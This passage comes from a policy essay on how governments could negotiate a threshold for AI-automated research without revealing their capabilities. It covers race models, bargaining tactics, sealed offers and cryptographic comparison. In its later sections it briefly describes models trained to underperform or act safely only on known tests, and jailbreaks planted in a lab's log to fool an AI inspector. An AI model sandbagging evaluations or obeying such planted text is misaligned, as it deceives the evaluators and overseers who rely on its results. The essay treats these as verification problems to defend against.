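If both states know each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, in which case the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead has room to be careful. If they find that they are nearly level, both may cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless decisiveness (m) is high, so the race is usually safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. In the one example they plot, this reverses when m is about 6. Nobody has measured m for a real race, so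 we don't know whether AI falls above or below that value.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had used a similar model and reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. The results differ mainly because the team with the highest performance always wins in the 2013 model, which amounts to infinite decisiveness.

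With an enmity of 0.9, a leader whose capability is 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.63 if it knows only its own capability. If it also knows that its rival is at 0.2, it chooses full safety, because the rival cannot catch up. If it knows instead that the rival is at 1.11, it chooses 0.1 and so accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster. When luck can decide the race, cutting safety in a near tie gains much less, and this worst case quickly becomes milder.

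Even when the winner is certain, more knowledge is not always worse. The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams whose capabilities could fall anywhere between zero and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if neither knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
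|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

Public knowledge raises the risk only in the last row. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their abstract they write without qualification that information increases the risks.

It is uncertain how decisive a race to automate AI research would be. If AI systems soon improve their successors, a lead of a few months could become permanent. If progress depends on scarce chips or lucky discoveries, a rival could still catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive in their final stages, as researchers learn what works. Disclosure may therefore do the most harm when governments are most likely to hold threshold talks, which is when they think automation is near.

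In both race models, each side chooses its level of safety once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time. Disclosure then has another benefit, because it can shorten the time a company takes to notice that its rival has sped up. Suppose both have slowed to 40 per cent of full speed so that safety research can keep up, and each sees the other's progress only after six months. A company that secretly returns to full speed gains a lead equal to 0.3 years of full-speed work (0.5 × 0.6) before its rival can respond. When the risk of disaster is moderate, mutual restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough. The length of the delay makes no difference at low risk, when the companies race anyway, or at high enough risk, when they can restrain themselves anyway. The paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United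 States and China.

Faster disclosure can still do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers companies that can stop for good but suspect that their rival never will. If each can quickly see whether the other has stopped, it may prefer to wait for the other to go first. When trust is moderate, greater transparency can therefore prevent an outcome in which both would have stopped at once, and that outcome returns only if detection becomes even faster.

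### Harm to one state and harm to everyone

A government may have good reason to hide a fact even if revealing it would make everyone safer. If the talks showed that Chinese laboratories were far behind, China would lose some bargaining power, but American companies would have less reason to rush. If the talks showed that the United States was far ahead, China might respond with more spying, which would hurt the United States. If China decided it could not win, it might also take fewer risks, which would help both countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states keep their military capabilities secret to get better bargains, even though secrecy makes war more likely.

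A disclosure can also benefit the state that makes it while adding to the general danger. The Soviet Union won great prestige by launching the first satellite in October 1957. The launch also showed the United States that it was slightly behind, and the Eisenhower administration sped up a programme it had treated as a low priority.

### What the race models leave out

In both race models, whatever a state learns about its rival is true, but Nikita Khrushchev's claim in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages" was false. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States went on to build more than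 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance cannot explain most of the build-up.

The models also assume that a state either knows its own capability exactly or knows that it doesn't. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were effectively ignorant, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. In both models, this shared ignorance is at least as safe as each side knowing only its own position. A government that measured its laboratories' capability to prepare for talks could therefore raise the risk before it disclosed anything. However, a government that is confidently wrong about that capability fits neither case. It might cut safety to win a race it had already lost, or relax when its rival was close behind.

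Companies also make most safety decisions. If Chinese diplomats learned from an American refusal that the two countries were nearly level, safety in Chinese laboratories would be affected only if the government passed the news on or pressed them to hurry. A refusal would also give a much vaguer picture of capabilities than in the models, where they are revealed exactly. In the basic version of both models, the losing side cannot cause a disaster, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when it can.

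Finally, neither race model includes the possibility that the two sides reach an agreement. Two governments that discovered they were nearly level could still agree to a binding threshold, and the duties it imposed might prevent the race that the discovery would otherwise encourage. If the talks collapsed after the discovery, both governments would know they were close and have no duties to slow the race.

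## Negotiating tactics that limit disclosure

Two governments that fear such a collapse can control much of what their talks reveal before an agreement by choosing safer subjects, letting outsiders propose the numbers, or comparing their limits in secret. Each tactic still reveals something, and a rival can use several of them to gather information.

### Choosing the agenda

Guest and Williams sort topics for track II talks by how likely they are to spread dangerous knowledge or disclose a country's capabilities.

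| Field | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from audits and risk assessments | Technical details of how a developer audits its own models |
| National rules | Whether one regulator works better than several | Which dangers are most urgent; what a government intends to do with AI |
| International rules | New institutions; red lines | What unreleased systems suggest about future dangers |
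| Preventing the spread of AI capabilities | Norms for publishing research | How companies protect model weights |
| Safety research | Detecting when a system behaves abnormally | Methods that also make systems more useful |
| Testing | Whether a model could evade human oversight | Whether a model could help with an attack |

For most of these topics, the risk depends on whether participants need non-public information to discuss them. Testing is a partial exception because evaluators often train or prompt a model to bring out the ability they are testing for. An expert who explains how to test for hacking skill may therefore also teach a rival how to produce it. Explaining how to test whether a model would escape its developer's control carries less of this risk, because a rival has less use for such a model.

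Experts from China, the United States and elsewhere have already proposed some red lines in public, so participants can discuss them further without revealing secrets. Guest and Williams caution that the discussion might be more productive if participants could cite non-public findings, such as experiments with unreleased systems, but that doing so would raise the risk of disclosure. This is a serious limitation for the sample clause, because the best evidence on whether 50 per cent is the right threshold would come from a laboratory near or past it.

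Before they mention a number, negotiators could still settle other terms, such as what counts as a research task, what a notice must contain and who receives it. If the agenda excludes some subjects, a rival can raise them informally and note which ones the delegates avoid. The Geneva talks of 2024 suggest that a refusal can be hard to interpret, since Americans who knew that China had declined to discuss runaway AI explained it in at least three incompatible ways. If both sides list the excluded subjects in advance, a delegate can decline to discuss one by citing the list.

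### Unofficial talks and outside drafts

In track II talks, participants can try out thresholds that no government has to defend. If a retired Chinese official suggests 60 per cent, Beijing can disown the figure, and the Americans can't be sure it came from Beijing.

The same freedom makes participants harder to control. They may share secrets to build trust, or hint at impressive secret projects that nobody in the room can check, which could lead a rival to overestimate their country's capabilities. Guest and Williams suggest debriefing participants afterwards to find out whether they have formed a distorted picture. A government can also abuse the format by sending an "unofficial" expert with official instructions. The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogues show that such meetings can produce shared definitions, but not that they can settle a threshold.

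Governments can also reveal less by letting an outsider write the draft. A government that proposes a figure has to choose from many possibilities, whereas one responding to a draft may only have to say yes or no. During the test ban talks, the United States and France could support Australia's wording when they moved to a threshold of zero, instead of writing their own. But objections to a draft also reveal information. A chairman can pass them on without names, which hides their source fairly well among five parties but not between two, where each knows that any objection it did not make came from the other. A government could also brief a friendly drafter in private, then study its rival's reaction to the draft without revealing that the proposal is its own.

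Scientists from rival countries can prepare for an agreement by developing verification methods together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union collaborated on ways to check nuclear limits during the Cold War. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas for two decades before they were adopted in the test ban treaty's monitoring system. He thinks an AI equivalent would need much shorter cycles. For example, experts from rival countries could label the tasks in an invented laboratory log as led by AI or by people. Their disagreements would show where the definition was loose, and no real laboratory would have to open its records.

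### Indicators from public tests

If the parties base the threshold on a public test, a proposal reveals little about released models beyond what a rival could find out for itself. SALT II similarly defined a heavy missile by comparison with the SS-19, which both sides already knew well.

If the best public model scores 30 on a test and a government refuses a threshold of 70, its rival may still suspect that the government has seen a much higher score from an unreleased model. A clause based on test scores would also be less accurate than one based on the share of AI-led tasks.

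Developers can also manipulate a test once they know what is in it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could train a model to underperform on specific tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. It proposes hardware that would keep the test secret from the developer and the model secret from the evaluator, and show both only the result.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of a version of this by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. OpenMined put the model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even its operator should be unable to read. The design lets Anthropic see the code that feeds questions to the model but not the questions themselves. Once everything was in place, the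 test took less than two hours. However, the model was GPT-2, which had been public for years, and the questions were public too. The trial showed that the procedure works between two organisations on good terms with nothing at stake, but not that rival governments would rely on it.

### Instructions fixed before the talks

A government can also set its opening figure and its concessions before it asks its laboratories how advanced they are, so that its offers cannot reflect the answers. It could use a simple formula, such as opening 30 percentage points above the highest figure that any company has published. Based on Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent, it would open at 56 per cent whether the country's laboratories were near the threshold or far from it. It could also wait exactly two weeks before every reply, so that a rival learned nothing from the delay.

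The protection lasts only while the government keeps to the plan. If the delegation suddenly drops the formula after a briefing at home, its rival will wonder what was in the briefing. The rival can try to provoke such a change by making a proposal that the instructions don't cover. Instructions can also leak, as happened with Washington's 2009 order that its diplomats plead unfamiliarity with Novichok.

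The main drawback is that a government might agree to a threshold its own laboratories have already passed. It could reduce this risk by letting officials who have seen the laboratories' figures veto the final text, but a late veto would reveal a great deal about its AI.

### Several thresholds in one package

A party can offer several thresholds as a package that the other side must accept or refuse as a whole, so a refusal doesn't show which thresholds the other side objects to. Suppose A offers thresholds for the share of AI-led tasks, the length of task AI can complete and the speed-up in research. A thinks B would find each acceptable with probability 0.8, independently of the others. B would then accept the package with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. If B refuses, the probability that it objects to the task share is 0.2 / (1 − 0.512), or about 0.41. If A had offered only the task-share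 threshold, a refusal would have shown that B objected to it.

Acceptance protects B less, because it shows that B would accept all three numbers. A can also defeat the tactic by changing one number at a time and watching when B's answer changes. The parties could prevent this by agreeing to consider only one package in each round.

*A Multi-dimensional Yao's Millionaire Protocol*, by Atallah and Du, gives a cryptographic version of the package. One party learns whether each of its numbers is higher than the other party's corresponding number. If any is not, neither party learns anything else about the other's numbers.

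A package can fail because of one item, as Russia's five-part proposal did at the OPCW in 2019. The agency's staff had said which group of chemicals did not qualify, so the main reason for the refusal was clear even though the items were packaged together.

### Blanket rules

START I covered nearly all missile telemetry, the nuclear test ban set its yield limit at zero, and the Chemical Weapons Convention banned toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose. Governments therefore did not have to name the signals, yields or chemicals that mattered most to them.

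For automated research, a comparable rule might require every large laboratory to report its share of AI-led tasks each quarter, whatever the share is, so neither government would have to propose a threshold. But the reports would disclose far more than a threshold does, so this tactic mostly postpones disclosure until the agreement is in force. It would also burden laboratories whose work raises no concern.

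A request for an exception reveals the most. If a government accepts the reporting rule for every laboratory except one, its rival will want to know what that laboratory does. A rival can exploit this by proposing a broad rule it doesn't expect to pass and noting which exceptions the other side requests.

### Sealed offers

Two governments can also give their limits secretly to a neutral party. Suppose A will accept any threshold from 20 to 60 and B any from 45 to 90, so their ranges overlap from 45 to 60. The neutral party can announce the midpoint of the overlap, 52.5, which both governments can accept without telling each other their limits.

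A can nevertheless work out B's lower limit. If A assumes that its own limit of 60 is the upper end of the overlap, the lower end must be 45, which is as far below 52.5 as 60 is above it. Even without this assumption, A knows that the overlap cannot extend beyond 60, so B's lower limit must lie between 45 and 52.5. B can find A's upper limit of 60 in the same way. If B refuses every threshold it expects its laboratories to pass within a year, A learns fairly precisely how far B expects them to get in that time.

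Choosing a random point in the overlap reveals less. If A's upper limit is 60 and the neutral party draws 57, A can be certain only that B's lower limit is somewhere from 0 to 57. The draw still makes some limits more likely than others. If B's limit were 55, the overlap would be five points wide, and a draw close to 57 would be eight times as likely as if B's limit were 20 and the overlap were 40 points wide.

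The neutral party must also draw only once. If it drew 14 times with the same limits, the lowest result would average 46, just above B's true limit.

#### When the offers are false

Either party can gain by misstating its limits. If A prefers low thresholds and claims an upper limit of 50 instead of 60, the overlap shrinks to between 45 and 50 and the midpoint falls to 47.5. If A claims 40, the overlap disappears and the talks fail. Drawing the threshold at random from the overlap does not remove this incentive, because the average draw is still the midpoint.

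The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this problem in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who submit sealed prices and split the difference. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere on a 100-point scale, and each side values every point equally. In the model's best-known outcome, a party in A's position with a true limit of 60 would claim about 48, and one in B's position with a limit of 45 would claim 55. They would reach no deal even though their true limits overlapped by 15 points, because agreement requires an overlap of at least 25.

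The neutral party can remove the reason to lie by choosing a number before it sees any offers. It then asks each government in private whether it accepts that number, and announces only whether both did. Neither government can change the number, so neither gains by lying about whether it is acceptable. However, a number picked at random from the whole scale would fall between 45 and 60 only 15 per cent of the time, so the procedure protects secrets partly by giving up many possible deals.

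A failed attempt can also reveal information. A learns nothing about B if A refused the number, but if A accepted it and then hears that there is no deal, it knows that B refused. Suppose B would accept the number with probability 0.4 if its laboratories were near the threshold and 0.8 if they were far from it. If A initially believed there was a 0.3 probability that B was near, B's refusal would raise that estimate to about 0.56.

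*Privacy and Data Balkanization* (2020) describes a similar check that lets buyers and sellers of data find out whether a deal is possible before they start expensive negotiations. If the bid does not exceed the seller's secret minimum, the seller never sees how much was bid. Governments could likewise check for common ground before sending delegations, although both would learn if the check failed.

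### Comparing limits without a neutral party

Sealed offers require someone both governments trust with their limits, who may be hard to find. In *EXTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) doubt that all states would accept a trusted third party for sensitive arms control data, even one within the United Nations.

Cryptography can replace the neutral party through secure computation, in which people calculate a result together from numbers that each keeps secret. For example, in 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked in *Protocols for Secure Computations* how two millionaires could find out who was richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth.

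Locked boxes can show how two states might compare the thresholds they would accept. Suppose thresholds come in steps of ten. State A will accept only 60 or lower, and state B only 50 or higher.

1. A labels ten boxes from 10 to 100. It puts a slip marked "yes" in every box up to 60 and "no" in the rest, then locks them all.
2. B, alone with the boxes, opens only the one labelled 50 and finds "yes".
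3. B destroys the other boxes unopened and tells A the answer.

B now knows that A would accept 50, but not that A would go up to 60. A knows that B's limit is 60 or below, but not which box B opened. With real boxes, A would have to trust B to open only one. Software can encrypt the ten answers so that B can unlock just one of them and A can't tell which.

Larger computations can also, for example, find the overlap between two secret ranges and reveal one random point in it. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) sets out conditions under which players can replace a trusted mediator just by exchanging messages. With standard encryption tools, two self-interested players can do this at least approximately.

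#### What the mathematics cannot protect

Secure computation keeps inputs secret without ensuring that they are true, and EXTRUST shows how a state could exploit this. Reinhold and colleagues designed it for governments that hoard software flaws for use in spying and cyberattacks. A government has less reason to keep a flaw secret if another government also holds it, because it can no longer count on the flaw to work and its own computers are exposed. EXTRUST compares the governments' lists and shows each government which of its flaws another also holds, without identifying the other holder. Each government pads its list with random entries to hide how many flaws it has.

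Reinhold and colleagues describe how a government could attack an early prototype of their system by guessing at a flaw it does not have and entering a description of it. A match would suggest that another government has that flaw. In threshold talks, government A could similarly enter a false limit of 30 to find out whether government B would accept anything that low. Several such comparisons would reveal B's limit as surely as a series of open offers. To prevent this, the parties would have to lock in their limits and allow only one comparison in each round of talks.

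The prototype was also vulnerable to guessing. It stored each description as a hash, a scrambled code that nobody can easily reverse, but a rival could hash possible descriptions on its own computers and look for matches unnoticed. A threshold in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so a rival could test them all almost instantly. A government that wants to lock in a secret number by publishing its hash must first combine the number with a long random string.

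A secure computation can keep each government's inputs private, but it still reveals the answer, even when it works perfectly. With two parties, one tends to receive the answer first and could walk away before the other gets it. EXTRUST, which lets governments check whether they hold the same software vulnerabilities, can hide which government holds a match only if at least three take part.

### Private methods for AI agreements

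Most recent work on methods for limiting disclosure is about checking what AI developers do, not bargaining over a threshold. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Several groups have proposed ways to do this but disagree about which technology governments could trust.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that confidential computing, which uses secure enclaves, may be highly applicable. Reinhold and colleagues rejected enclaves for EXTRUST because every state would have to trust that the country making the hardware had not built in a back door. China could easily raise this objection to an American chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (June 2026) proposes a system meant to work without chips that both sides trust. It controls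 how information leaves the machines and reruns computations to check them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, would take over this checking "if and when they become viable".

An AI system could also do the inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes systems that would analyze secret data and release only a non-sensitive result, and estimated in 2025 that they were one to four years away. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) makes a similar case for using trusted models on problems too large for cryptography. Such a system could read a laboratory's whole task log and report only whether AI led at least half of the tasks, so human inspectors would not have to read hundreds of entries. But the first paper warns that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy.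 The model would also need to resist jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into ignoring its instructions, because a laboratory could plant one in its own log.

The INF Treaty provides a precedent for inspecting with a physical test that gives one narrow result. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that inspectors could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons, because the two carried different arrangements of warheads. Software has no equivalent physical signature, so someone inspecting AI research would depend on the laboratory's records being complete.

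Daley accepts that a well-specified zero-knowledge protocol can limit what an exchange of messages reveals. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that these results do not show whether a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile state. A rival could combine many harmless answers with satellite images, hiring records and data on electricity use. Daley therefore wants the parties to test how much leaks under repeated queries, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and let the inspected side check what inspectors collected.

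Bargaining over a threshold is technically much easier than monitoring a training run, because it only requires comparing a few numbers, which governments could do with existing tools. They would have more trouble agreeing on what to compare and persuading each other to enter true limits.

### How the tactics compare

These ratings are rough judgements based on the cases and examples, and cover disclosure during the talks.

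| Tactic | Protection | Loss of precision | Ease of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer agenda | Medium: refusals remain visible | Low, though it may only postpone the number | Medium: a rival can probe outside the agenda |
| Track II talks | Medium: governments can disown figures | High: nothing is binding | High: experts may boast or carry secret instructions |
| Outside draft | Medium, but weaker with two parties | Low | Medium: a government can brief the drafter |
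| Public tests | High for released models, low for others | High | High: developers can train models to underperform |
| Fixed instructions | High until they leak or change | Medium: the number may suit nobody's laboratories | Medium: a rival can force new instructions |
| Package | Medium after a refusal, low after acceptance | Low | Medium: a rival can vary one item at a time |
| Blanket rule | High unless a party asks for exceptions | High: it covers harmless work too | Medium: a rival can use it to draw out exceptions |
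| Sealed offers, midpoint | Low | Low | High: both sides gain by misstating limits |
| Sealed offers, random point | Medium | Low | High, for the same reason |
| Number chosen before the offers | High, but many attempts fail | Low | Low if the parties try only once |
| Secure computation | Depends on the answer it reveals | Low | Medium: false inputs and repeated queries |

Negotiators can combine some of these tactics. An outside expert could draft a clause with a single threshold, and the two governments could then use secure computation to find out whether both accept it. Fixed instructions would add protection if each government chose its answer without consulting its laboratories, but the answer would then be less useful.

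The two governments would do better to agree on a procedure for sealed offers before either has collected figures from its laboratories. If a delegation first asks for sealed offers the day after its rival proposes 50 per cent, the request will look like a reaction to that number.
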